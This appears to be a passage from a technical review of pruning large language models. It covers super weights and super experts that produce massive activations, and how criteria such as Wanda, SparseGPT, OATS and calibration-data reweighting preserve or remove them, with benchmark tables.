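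The training procedure may also have produced this pattern. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features. The comparisons between original and pruned models, however, used the same seed. Rare features receive few training updates, so they may match only because they started from the same random values and barely changed. Surviving features were also no more important to the models' predictions. Switching off one of the 100 best-matched features changed the output about as much as switching off one of the 100 worst-matched, with a difference of at most 1.2%.

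## Single weights and experts that create the outliers

Wanda and similar scores rank billions of weights, and misranking almost any one of them does little harm. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found exceptions, which they call super weights. When they set one such weight in LLaMA-7B to zero and changed nothing else, the model wrote gibberish. Most of the models they examined have no more than three super weights, and the most they found was six, in Phi-3-mini.

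### How one weight creates a massive activation

Super weights are in the down projection, the last matrix of a feedforward block. If $z$ is the block's intermediate vector for one token, the amount that the block adds to channel $j$ of the residual stream is

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,z_k$$

Normally this sum consists of thousands of small terms, but at the first token the product of the gate and up projections can make one entry of $z$ very large. If the weight that multiplies this entry in row $j$ is also unusually large, their product dominates the sum and $y_j$ becomes a massive activation. The residual connections then carry it through the later layers at nearly the same size. In LLaMA-7B, the super weight is in row 3968 and column 7003 of layer 2, counting layers from zero. Setting this weight to zero shrank the massive activation by 75%.

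The super weights that Yu and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B are in rows 2533 and 4743, the same channels where Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier found massive activations. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) later ran the same kind of search on other models in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. The table combines their coordinates with those from Yu and colleagues.

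| Model | Layer | Row (channel in the stream) | Column (intermediate coordinate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2 | 3968 | 7003 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1 | 1415, 2533 | 7890 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 3 | 4743 | 7678 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 400, 698, 1159, 2029 | 1417 |
| LLaMA-30B | 3 | 5633 | 12817, 17439 |
| LLaMA-30B | 10 | 5633 | 14386 |

Some models have several super weights in one column, so a single large intermediate value feeds several channels. This may explain why the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B come in pairs with a nearly constant ratio of 1.7. If one intermediate value produces both members of a pair, their ratio is the ratio of the two weights. The second weight, in row 1415, is listed only for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model whose text part is a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B. It is probably in LLaMA2-7B too, because instruction fine-tuning left the super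 weights at the same coordinates in both models that Yu and colleagues checked.

In LLaMA-30B, weights in two layers write to the same channel, so the activation can build up in steps. Yu and colleagues say that super weights are always in an early layer, but their list includes one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers.

### Finding the weight in one forward pass

The search needs one short prompt and no calibration data. Yu and colleagues run the prompt through the model once and record the largest input and output values of each down projection. In LLaMA-7B, both peak sharply in layer 2. The positions of the input and output peaks give the super weight's column and row, respectively. They then set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the very large activations have mostly disappeared.

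A single prompt could mislead if the largest spikes moved from text to text. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked this in OLMo-1B with 1,000 passages from WikiText. Of the 58 weight positions that produced the largest spikes in at least one passage, nine did so in every passage. The original list has only two super weights for this model, both in layer 1, while the nine positions extend to layer 12. A weight that produces a consistent spike is therefore only a candidate until removing it shows whether the model depends on it.

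### What happens without it

The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B. Accuracy is the average over seven zero-shot tasks.

| Change to LLaMA-7B | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.11% |
| Remove the super weight | 1,211 | 764 | 35.14% |
| Remove the 7,000 largest other weights | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.22% |
| Remove the super weight but restore the massive activation | 721 | 476 | 50.09% |

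Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so its size alone doesn't explain the damage.

In the last row, Yu and colleagues test whether the weight matters only because of the massive activation. They put the activation back at the layer where it first appears, and report that this recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high. On two of the seven tasks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the restored model's scores match the original model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is about 31%. Perplexity recovers even less, falling from 1,211 to 721, which makes up only a tenth of the loss on a logarithmic scale.

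This is surprising, since Sun, Chen and colleagues could replace massive activations with fixed averages without hurting performance. Yu and colleagues point out that the weight acts on its channel for every token, so restoring one value leaves the other tokens' values changed. If LLaMA-7B also has a second sink token, as LLaMA2-7B does, restoring a single value would leave that token without its massive activation.

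Without the super weight, the model gives common words more probability. Over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, while the probability of a full stop rose fivefold and of a comma tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the model without the super weight ranked "the" first, at 9.0%. Puccetti and colleagues saw the same shift towards common words when they disabled BERT's outlier channels.

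The size of the weight matters much less than its presence. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that a moderate increase slightly improved average accuracy. In LLaMA-7B, the WinoGrande score rose from 70.0% to 71.1% and the HellaSwag score fell from 56.9% to 56.8%. We would expect such small changes if the weight mainly makes one entry dominate the first token's vector, because normalisation then removes most of the effect of further growth.

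### The 2026 replication

Subramanian and colleagues removed the published super weights from five models. In five others, they removed the two largest weights they could find in the down projections. ARC-Easy is a test of school science questions, each with four possible answers.

| Model | How they chose the weights | Number removed | WikiText perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | published coordinates | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
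| OLMo-7B | published coordinates | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | published coordinates | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | published coordinates | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | published coordinates | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | largest magnitude | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | largest magnitude | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
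| Llama-3.2-1B | largest magnitude | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | largest magnitude | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | largest magnitude | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The first half of the table clearly replicates the earlier result. It also shows again that multiple-choice scores can badly understate damage, since OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly with a perplexity of 42,024.

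Subramanian and colleagues conclude from the second half that not all language models have weights like these. But they didn't run the activation-based search on those five models, so the result shows only that magnitude is a poor way to find super weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, but removing them had no effect.

There is direct evidence against the conclusion for one of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B. Su, Li and colleagues searched it for activation spikes and found four super weights. When they removed these and asked the model to solve $3x+7=25$, it repeated meaningless fragments. They give only sample answers for this model, not benchmark scores. Llama-3.2-3B probably has super weights too, since it collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations. Gemma-2-9B may really have none, because the same treatment did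 it little harm.

Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the most important weights in OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and froze the rest. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down projections instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once. If the result holds, repairing a pruned model by adjusting only its most sensitive weights is likely to fail.

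### Super experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feedforward blocks, called experts, instead of a single large block. A router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, 6,144 in all, and uses eight per layer for each token.

Su, Li and colleagues found that a handful of these experts create the model's massive activations. They call an expert a super expert if the largest value its down projection produces is in the top 0.5% of all experts and more than a tenth of the overall maximum. The expert must also be in a layer where massive activations form. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts, numbers 68, 92 and 82, which are in layers 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The three largest down-projection outputs in the model are 744, 540 and 430, and the fourth is 63.5. All three experts write to channel 940, each through one super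 weight, so the massive activation grows in three steps. Removing all three eliminates it.

The next table shows the effect of skipping these experts whenever the router chose them. Mean accuracy covers nine tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the model must work out in writing.

| Model | Experts removed | WikiText perplexity | Mean accuracy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
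| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 89.6% → 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3% → 43.9% | 37.8% → 9.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8% → 49.4% | 57.3% → 24.3% |

Removing the same number of random experts changed the mean by less than 0.2 points, even when they came from the same layers.

Long written reasoning suffered most. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 88.0% to 1.4% in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering. It repeated itself until it reached its output limit. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 97.6% to 4.0% on the same test, but its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, an increase that would count as moderate in many pruning papers.

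The DeepSeek-R1 comparison is harder to interpret than the others because five of the model's ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token. A random draw of experts rarely includes a shared one, so some of the damage may come from losing shared experts rather than from losing massive activations.

The collapse has the same cause as in ordinary models. The router of Qwen3-30B-A3B is strongly biased toward the super experts for the first token and spreads other tokens more evenly. Removing the super experts cut the attention to the first token by about 90%, so the attention sinks nearly disappeared. Large outputs alone don't make an expert critical. Three experts in the last layer also produce extreme values, but removing them left perplexity at 8.71.

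### Which criteria would keep a super weight

Nobody seems to have published a list of which super weights survive Wanda or SparseGPT, though it would be quick to check. When Sun and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights with Wanda, the super weight almost certainly survived. The pruned model had a perplexity of 7.26, whereas removing the super weight alone raises perplexity to 1,211, and Wanda doesn't adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

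The same argument applies to magnitude pruning. At 50% sparsity it gave LLaMA-7B a perplexity of 17.29, which is bad but far below 1,211. Super weights are not the largest weights in a model, but the one in LLaMA-7B is large enough to remain when the smaller half of the weights is removed. Magnitude pruning must therefore damage this model in some other way, possibly by removing smaller weights in the gate and up projections that help create the large intermediate value.

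By a rough estimate, Wanda's score for a super weight behind one of the larger massive activations in LLaMA2-7B is more than 15,000 times its score for an ordinary weight in the same row, which strongly protects the super weight from pruning. The score is the size of a weight times the norm of its input, so it is at least the largest value the weight adds to the output for any one token, which is about 1,500 for this super weight. An ordinary output in the same row is around 0.2 and is the sum of 11,008 terms. If the terms are independent and of similar size, each is about 0.002, which gives an ordinary weight a score of about 0.09 over 2,048 tokens.

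Wanda protects the weight that creates a massive activation far better than the weights that take it as input in later layers, which get only about twice the ordinary protection. This is because the down projection receives its input without normalisation, while the later layers receive a normalised copy of the residual stream.

Wanda's neglect of correlations doesn't matter for super weights either. *Super-Tuning* (2026) shows that the metric gives the exact reconstruction error from deleting a single weight, and deleting one super weight is enough to damage the model.

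SparseGPT's score is lower if other inputs can reproduce the spike. But even if they could reproduce 99.99% of the spike's squared size, the unsquared score would fall only a hundredfold and remain far above an ordinary weight's. SparseGPT could then also use those inputs to rebuild most of the activation.

Calibration text that omits the beginning-of-text marker could undermine this protection in some models. Gemma-7B has massive activations only if the text starts with that marker, and the model collapses without those activations. If the marker is missing during calibration, the spike never appears, so a super weight's score is based on its ordinary inputs and only the weight's own size would protect it. This is an inference from the score, and testing it would take two pruning runs, one with the marker and one without.

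Criteria based on gradients may be less reliable. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score a weight by

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. This measures how much the loss responds to a small proportional change in the weight. Setting about 1,500 weights with extreme scores to zero brought LLaMA-3.2-3B close to zero on most of their tests, while choosing the same number by magnitude or gradient alone did much less harm. Most of the weights they found are in the last layers, so they are largely different from super weights.

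A super weight could get a low score under this rule because a gradient measures the slope at the weight's current value and can miss a sharp change near zero. Small changes to the weight have little effect, as the experiments with different multipliers showed, but removing it severely damages the model.

Yu and colleagues found that two existing methods for rounding weights to fewer bits protect the super weight in LLaMA-7B, although their designers did not know it existed. AWQ, which uses input sizes to find important weights, scales the super weight up by a factor of 12 before rounding. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05% of weights, including the super weight, in 16 bits.

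### Which criteria would keep a super expert

Frequency pruning, which removes the experts that process the fewest tokens, can fail badly in models with super experts. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the original model and seven versions adapted to label online comments with optimised instructions or learned vectors. The model's super experts process 0.1 to 1.3 times as many tokens as an average expert, so they are often candidates for removal.

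When the team removed the least-used three quarters of the experts in each layer, the original model and four of the adapted versions gave no readable answers. Removing only half had the same effect on two versions. When the team removed the same number of experts from these two but kept the super experts, the versions scored 0.803 and 0.768, compared with 0.816 and 0.805 before pruning, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that removing the super experts, not the amount of pruning, caused the collapse. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the failure of frequency pruning on DeepSeek-V2-Lite to the loss of a single super expert.

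Other criteria use the size of an expert's output. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) describes three. EAN adds up the norms of the expert's outputs over all the tokens it processes, MAN averages them, and REAP averages them after multiplying each by the router's weight. A rarely used super expert could be pruned under a sum but kept under an average.

For example, an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes 128 of every 2,048 tokens. If each output has a norm of 5, the norms sum to 640 and average 5. Suppose a super expert processes only 13 tokens, and its outputs have a norm of 5 for 12 of them and 430 for the other. Its norms sum to 490 and average about 38. EAN would rank it below the average expert, while MAN would rank it far above. REAP should protect it even more, because the router gives super experts unusually large weights at the first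 token. The norm of 5 is assumed, so the example shows only the direction of the effect, not its size.

Some indirect evidence supports this reasoning. *REAP the Experts* (2025) reports that models pruned with REAP keep high accuracy on a wide range of generation tasks, which would be unlikely if the method often removed super experts from models that need them. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) instead gives more weight to errors on tokens that pass through rarely used experts. This should also help preserve super experts, although the paper's stated aim is to preserve specialised ones.

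Protecting super experts isn't always necessary. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has two, with outputs of up to 43,000 and 52,700, far larger than any in Qwen3. When Aleksandrov and colleagues removed both, the original model's score stayed about the same (0.63 before and 0.66 after), and the worst-affected adapted version fell only from 0.784 to 0.726. Each attention head in gpt-oss has a learned extra softmax entry that lets it attend to no token, so it doesn't need a sink token, as expected under the softmax account. A criterion based on output size would still keep both experts, using space that might be more useful for other experts.

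## Methods that separate outliers or reweight the calibration data

Pruning with a score such as Wanda's can only keep a weight or remove it. *OATS* (Zhang and Papyan, 2024) replaces each weight matrix with the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank matrix. A matrix of rank $r$ is the product of a $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ matrix and an $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix, so storing it takes $r(d_{\text{out}}+d_{\text{in}})$ numbers instead of $d_{\text{out}}d_{\text{in}}$.

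### OATS step by step

For each weight matrix $W$, OATS does the following:

1. It measures the norm of every input channel on the calibration text and puts the norms in a diagonal matrix $D$, with $D_{jj}=\lVert X_j\rVert_2$. It then multiplies $W$ by $D$, which enlarges the columns that read outlier channels.
2. Starting with $S=0$, it sets $L$ to the best rank-$r$ approximation of $WD-S$, then sets $S$ to the largest entries of $WD-L$ in each row, with zeros elsewhere. It repeats this 80 times.
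3. It undoes the scaling, which gives $\hat W=(S+L)D^{-1}$. Dividing by $D$ only rescales columns, so $S$ keeps its zeros and $L$ keeps its rank.

The low-rank part $L$ and the sparse part $S$ share one parameter budget. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at 50% compression, if $L$ gets 30% of the remaining parameters, it has rank 307 and $S$ keeps 35% of its entries, compared with 50% for a matrix that Wanda prunes at the same compression.

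The quantity that OATS minimises is

$$\lVert WD - S - L\rVert_F^2$$

which is the reconstruction error without the correlations between channels. Wanda makes the same approximation, and OATS without a low-rank part is exactly Wanda. Any difference between their results therefore comes from the low-rank part.

The table gives accuracy on ten MMLU subjects at 50% compression.

| Model | Original | Wanda | SparseGPT | OATS |
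|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 70.3% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 60.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium (14B) | 76.8% | 69.8% | 67.6% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 65.0% | 49.8% | 53.6% | 56.5% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 79.6% | 72.0% | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.0% | 55.4% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

OATS leads the better of the other two methods by only 0.1 to 2.1 points on eight zero-shot tasks. Its advantage grows with compression. At 30% compression, Wanda is slightly ahead on MMLU for LLaMA-3-70B. At 60%, with all methods using OWL (Outlier Weighed Layerwise Sparsity) to give each layer its own sparsity, OATS scores 44.5% on LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 39.5% for SparseGPT and 31.2% for Wanda.

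OATS needs only a small low-rank part, $L$. At 50% compression, LLaMA-3-8B scores 56.5% whether $L$ holds 10% or 30% of the remaining parameters. *HASSLE-free* (2025) tested OATS on the same model at the same compression, using sparse parts that suit GPUs. Keeping three of every eight weights leaves a quarter of the parameter budget for $L$ and gave perplexities of 16.87, 11.43 and 18.53 on three text datasets. Keeping two of every eight leaves half the budget for $L$ and raised the perplexities to 21.03, 14.54 and 24.15.

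Outlier channels may explain why the low-rank term $L$ helps so much. A matrix with a single nonzero column has rank one, so $L$ could represent six outlier columns exactly using six of its 307 ranks. But the procedure does not require $L$ to hold the outliers, and Zhang and Papyan did not check where those columns end up.

### Which outliers the scaling protects

Zhang and Papyan tested the scaling step on Phi-3 Mini at 40% compression. Removing it raised perplexity from 11.50 to 18.34 but lowered MMLU accuracy only from 65.8% to 65.3%. When they used the scaling to fit the low-rank part $L$ but chose the entries of $S$ by plain magnitude, perplexity was 12.49. So $L$ can provide most of the benefit of scaling, as expected from the rank-one argument.

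They also replaced each channel's norm with the median size of its activations, which a few extreme values barely affect. At 50% compression, perplexity rose from 15.18 to 18.59 and MMLU accuracy fell from 60.0% to 55.5%. They conclude that the scaling works because it is sensitive to outliers.

This is true only of rare outliers. A channel that is large at three quarters of the tokens also has a large median, so the median still protects the outlier channels that Dettmers and colleagues described. The median ignores massive activations and other values that are large at fewer than half of the tokens. The result is therefore evidence against BaWA's claim that Wanda gives too much weight to rare values. It isn't decisive, because the median also gives too little weight to intermediate coordinates in the feedforward block that are active for only a minority of tokens, whether or not they contain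 outliers.

Compressing a model with OATS is slow. One iteration on one layer of LLaMA-3-8B takes 17.1 seconds on an A40 GPU, so 80 iterations on all 32 layers take about 12 hours. For LLaMA-3-70B, the same calculation gives about 11 days. Zhang and Papyan found that 20 iterations gave nearly the same results on that model, which would cut the time to just under three days. The compressed model can run faster than one compressed by ordinary pruning. On a CPU, Phi-3 Medium at 40% compression generated 6.86 tokens per second with OATS and 5.08 with unstructured pruning, but the advantage disappeared when the model processed 256 tokens at once.

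### Whether to ignore correlations

*3BASiL* (2026) also splits each matrix into a sparse and a low-rank part, but it minimises the full reconstruction error together with a penalty on changes to the weights:

$$\tfrac12\lVert (W-S-L)X\rVert_F^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W-S-L\rVert_F^2$$

Zhang and Papyan chose not to do this. They cite the DSNoT paper for the claim that methods that prioritize reconstruction error can damage models with outlier features. Their own results offer little support for that claim, since SparseGPT, which uses the correlations, beats Wanda on MMLU in three of the five models above.

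Other evidence also suggests that the correlations are worth using. Liu, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2025), in *AWP*, keep the ordinary reconstruction error and change only the solver. They start from Wanda's solution $\Theta$ and repeatedly replace it with

$$\Theta+\eta\,(W-\Theta)\,C,\qquad C=\tfrac1n XX^\top$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\eta$ is a step size. After each step, they keep only the largest entries in every row. On LLaMA-2-7B this lowered Wanda's perplexity from 10.09 to 9.44 at 60% sparsity and from 70.04 to 22.10 at 70%. SparseGPT reached 9.58 at 60%. Reducing the reconstruction error further thus made these models better, at least on WikiText, although they have outlier channels.

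### Preserving the differences between inputs

The layer Hessian is a sum over calibration tokens, so a method can change it without changing the solver. A more general form is

$$H=\sum_t w_t\,(x_t-c)(x_t-c)^\top$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$. SparseGPT normally gives every token the same weight $w_t=1$ and sets $c$ to zero. Three recent methods change $c$, the weights, or the tokens in the sum.

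Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, in effect set $c$ to the average input. Their motive was not outliers but a group of neurons in the gate and up projections that turn similar inputs into very different outputs and are unusually sensitive to pruning. To preserve such separations, they pair each token with a random one from the same text and collect the differences between their inputs in a matrix $\Delta X$. The difference Hessian is then

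$$H_\Delta=\Delta X\,\Delta X^\top,\qquad \mathbb{E}[H_\Delta]=2\big(XX^\top-s\,\bar x\bar x^\top\big)$$

where $s$ is the number of tokens and $\bar x$ is their average input. The second formula shows that random pairing only estimates twice the centred version of $H$. Subtracting the average directly gave almost identical models.

Using $H_\Delta$ alone lets the average output drift, so their method, Whisper, mixes in 1% of the ordinary Hessian:

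$$\tilde H = 0.01\,H+0.99\,\frac{\mu}{\mu_\Delta}\,H_\Delta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu_\Delta$ are the average diagonal entries of $H$ and $H_\Delta$. SparseGPT then runs as usual, using $\tilde H$ for the gate and up projections and $H$ everywhere else.

| Model | Sparsity | SparseGPT, perplexity | Whisper, perplexity | SparseGPT, mean score | Whisper, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2:4 | 8.18 | 7.56 | 41.2% | 42.0% |
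| LLaMA-2-7B | 65% | 10.64 | 9.46 | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2:4 | 4.71 | 4.51 | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 50% | 7.80 | 7.64 | 53.2% | 53.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2:4 | 11.19 | 10.18 | 41.6% | 42.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 2:4 | 4.20 | 4.06 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 2:4 | 7.47 | 6.91 | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2:4 | 7.80 | 7.65 | 57.8% | 58.1% |

The gains are modest but consistent, and they take little extra time. Pruning LLaMA-2-7B took 374 seconds with Whisper and 348 with SparseGPT. Whisper also improved ALPS, a slower and more accurate solver, in eight of nine tests on LLaMA-2. All these perplexities make the pruned models look somewhat better than they are, because the calibration text and the test text both came from WikiText. The mean scores come from six other tests and don't have this bias.

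Whisper is a clear case where higher reconstruction error gave a better model. In one gate projection of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Kong and colleagues found that relying more on $H_\Delta$ preserved differences between outputs better but reproduced the outputs less accurately. Perplexity still improved until the ordinary Hessian's share fell below about 0.1%.

They did not measure outliers, but centring should weaken the protection of outlier channels, much as *STADE* does by using the standard deviation. If six of 4,096 channels have the mean of 40 and standard deviation of 5 from that example, and the others a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, $\tilde H$ lowers the protection factor from about 40 to about 5.5, ignoring correlations, which is close to the factor for RIA. A channel with massive activations at only two tokens has an average near zero, so centring hardly changes its protection.

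Less protection for outlier channels can't be the whole explanation, though, because the query, key and value matrices read the same channels, yet using $\tilde H$ for attention slightly raised perplexity. The original motive also has some support. Kong and colleagues put the differences into Wanda's score, which becomes $|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert\Delta X_j\rVert_2$, in a version called Wisp. On LLaMA-2-7B with 2:4 sparsity, it lowered perplexity from 10.53 to 9.52. Pairing each token with its most similar one gave 9.42, and choosing the pairs that each neuron separates most gave 9.20. Centring alone therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gain, and focusing on similar inputs adds the rest.

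### Weighting tokens by the outcome

Pruning often badly damages reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. *OBC-Prune* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on such solutions and changes the token weights $w_t$ so that tokens leading to correct answers count for more.

They have the original model attempt each math problem 16 times and keep 128 problems that it solves on some attempts but not others. From each they take one correct and one incorrect solution. To find out how much a sentence matters, they stop all later tokens from attending to it and measure the average change in the model's predictions. They subtract the average effect of the earlier sentences, and a softmax turns the results into shares $e_k$ that add up to one over the solution. A token in sentence $k$ then gets the weight

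$$w_t=\begin{cases}1+2e_k & \text{in a correct solution}\\ \max(0.1,\;1-0.5e_k) & \text{in an incorrect one}\end{cases}$$

The table compares this with three other choices of calibration text at 50% sparsity. RAC uses the model's own solutions without selecting among them, while SSGR selects them by difficulty and length. The scores are accuracy on MATH-500. The DeepSeek model is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

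| Model and solver | Original | C4 | RAC | SSGR | OBC-Prune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SparseGPT | 88.4% | 4.8% | 37.0% | 52.0% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, SparseGPT | 94.8% | 54.8% | 81.2% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, SparseGPT | 96.0% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, Wanda | 88.6% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 65.6% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B, ALPS | 88.6% | 76.0% | 77.6% | 85.2% | 85.8% |

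Calibrating on well-chosen solutions instead of web text brings most of the improvement and also helps models finish their answers. When Nguyen and colleagues pruned the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with SparseGPT, 52.2% of its MATH-500 answers ran almost to the maximum length after calibration on C4, compared with 19.6% for SSGR and 16.2% for OBC-Prune.

The token weights themselves may contribute little, because the formula makes them nearly equal. In a solution with 100 sentences, an average sentence has a share of 1%, so its tokens get a weight of 1.02 if the answer is correct. If a sentence's effect is larger than every other sentence's by 1, already a large average change in the predictions, its tokens still get only 1.05. The choice of solutions may therefore explain more of OBC-Prune's lead than the weights do.

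An ablation on the 1.5-billion-parameter model is inconclusive. Giving all sentences in a solution the same share lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 75.0%, but each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the minimum weight of 0.1, and accuracy changed to 77.0%. Since $1-0.5e_k$ is never below 0.5, that minimum can't have had any effect, so small differences in these tests are probably noise.

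The method doesn't target outliers, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure them. A token's weight multiplies all its channels equally and can't exceed 3, so it can have little effect on a channel whose squared activations are 1,200 times the usual size. Their reported running times are for evaluation, where OBC-Prune is faster because the pruned models write shorter answers. Calibration requires at least 2,048 complete solutions and a partial model run for every sentence in the 256 solutions it keeps.

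### Calibrating on text the model generates

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDecoding*, leave the weights equal and change which tokens enter the sum. The original model answers prompts from the kind of task it will later perform, and the Hessian includes only the tokens it generates:

$$H=\sum_m\sum_{t\in\mathcal D_m}x_t^{(m)}x_t^{(m)\top}$$

where $\mathcal D_m$ contains the generated positions in answer $m$. They leave out the prompt, since their aim is to match the inputs that the model sees while writing.

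They compared this with C4, using a million tokens of each. The table gives scores on WritingBench, where another language model rates 1,000 pieces of writing from 1 to 10. The unpruned 14B model scores 5.97, and the unpruned 32B model scores 6.48.

| Model and sparsity | C4, Wanda | C4, SparseGPT | Generated text, Wanda | Generated text, SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 50% | 4.94 | 4.62 | 5.23 | 5.35 |
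| Qwen3-14B, 2:4 | 2.41 | 1.85 | 3.30 | 4.18 |
| Qwen3-32B, 50% | 5.52 | 5.34 | 5.71 | 6.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2:4 | 3.34 | 2.99 | 4.39 | 5.31 |

Calibrating on generated text helps in every case. In all four rows, Wanda does better than SparseGPT with C4 but worse with generated text. This would be expected if SparseGPT's compensation updates fit the calibration text closely, which improves results when that text resembles the text the model is later used on and worsens them otherwise.

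The Llama models gained much less. With 2:4 sparsity and SparseGPT, LLaMA-3.1-8B's score rose from 1.34 to 1.52 (3.70 unpruned), and LLaMA-3.3-70B's rose from 3.10 to 3.29 (4.65 unpruned). On 100 tasks that ask for a complete Python class, generated text raised the share of correct answers by 4 to 15 points across the four models at both sparsities, but most of the 2:4 models still did poorly. Qwen3-14B, for example, rose from 0% to 6%, compared with 36% before pruning.

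Most of the benefit seems to come from the kind of text rather than from which model wrote it. When Wang and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-14B on text from the 32B model, it scored 5.23 at 50% sparsity and 4.13 with 2:4, close to the 5.35 and 4.18 from its own text. A transformer of this type computes the same activations for a given text whether it reads or writes it, so generating the text affects calibration only by determining which tokens it contains. The unpruned model writes the calibration text, so the text contains none of the pruned model's mistakes.

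Wang and colleagues did measure how well each source matches the inputs during writing. For each weight matrix, they calculated the largest relative gap between the reconstruction error on calibration text and on new generated text, over all possible changes to the weights:

$$\epsilon=\max_{\Delta W}\frac{\big|\mathcal L_{\text{cal}}(\Delta W)-\mathcal L_{\text{gen}}(\Delta W)\big|}{\mathcal L_{\text{gen}}(\Delta W)}$$

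When they restricted this comparison to the 1% of directions in which the inputs are largest in Qwen3-14B, the gap was smaller for generated text than for C4 in 274 of 280 matrices, and the median gap for C4 was about 2.3 times as large. Outlier channels probably dominate those directions, but the team did not look at individual channels.

Leaving out the prompt also keeps the first token's massive activations out of the calibration data, because the first token always belongs to the prompt. A super weight would lose the high score that the spike normally gives it, as in the earlier example of Gemma-7B without its beginning-of-text marker. Yet the pruned models did not collapse, and they wrote better than those calibrated on C4, even with Wanda, which can't rebuild a lost activation. So at 50% sparsity, the Qwen3 models either keep any super weights they have because the weights themselves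 are large, or don't depend on them. The evidence is indirect, since nobody checked which weights survived.

Most of the time this method takes is spent generating a million tokens. Wang and colleagues don't report how long that took, but at the 96 tokens per second they measured for the unpruned LLaMA-3.1-8B, it would take about three hours, and much less if the model generated many answers at once. Their pruned models generate text 1.34 to 1.48 times faster than unpruned ones, but the speedup comes from new GPU code for sparse matrices, which would work with any calibration text.
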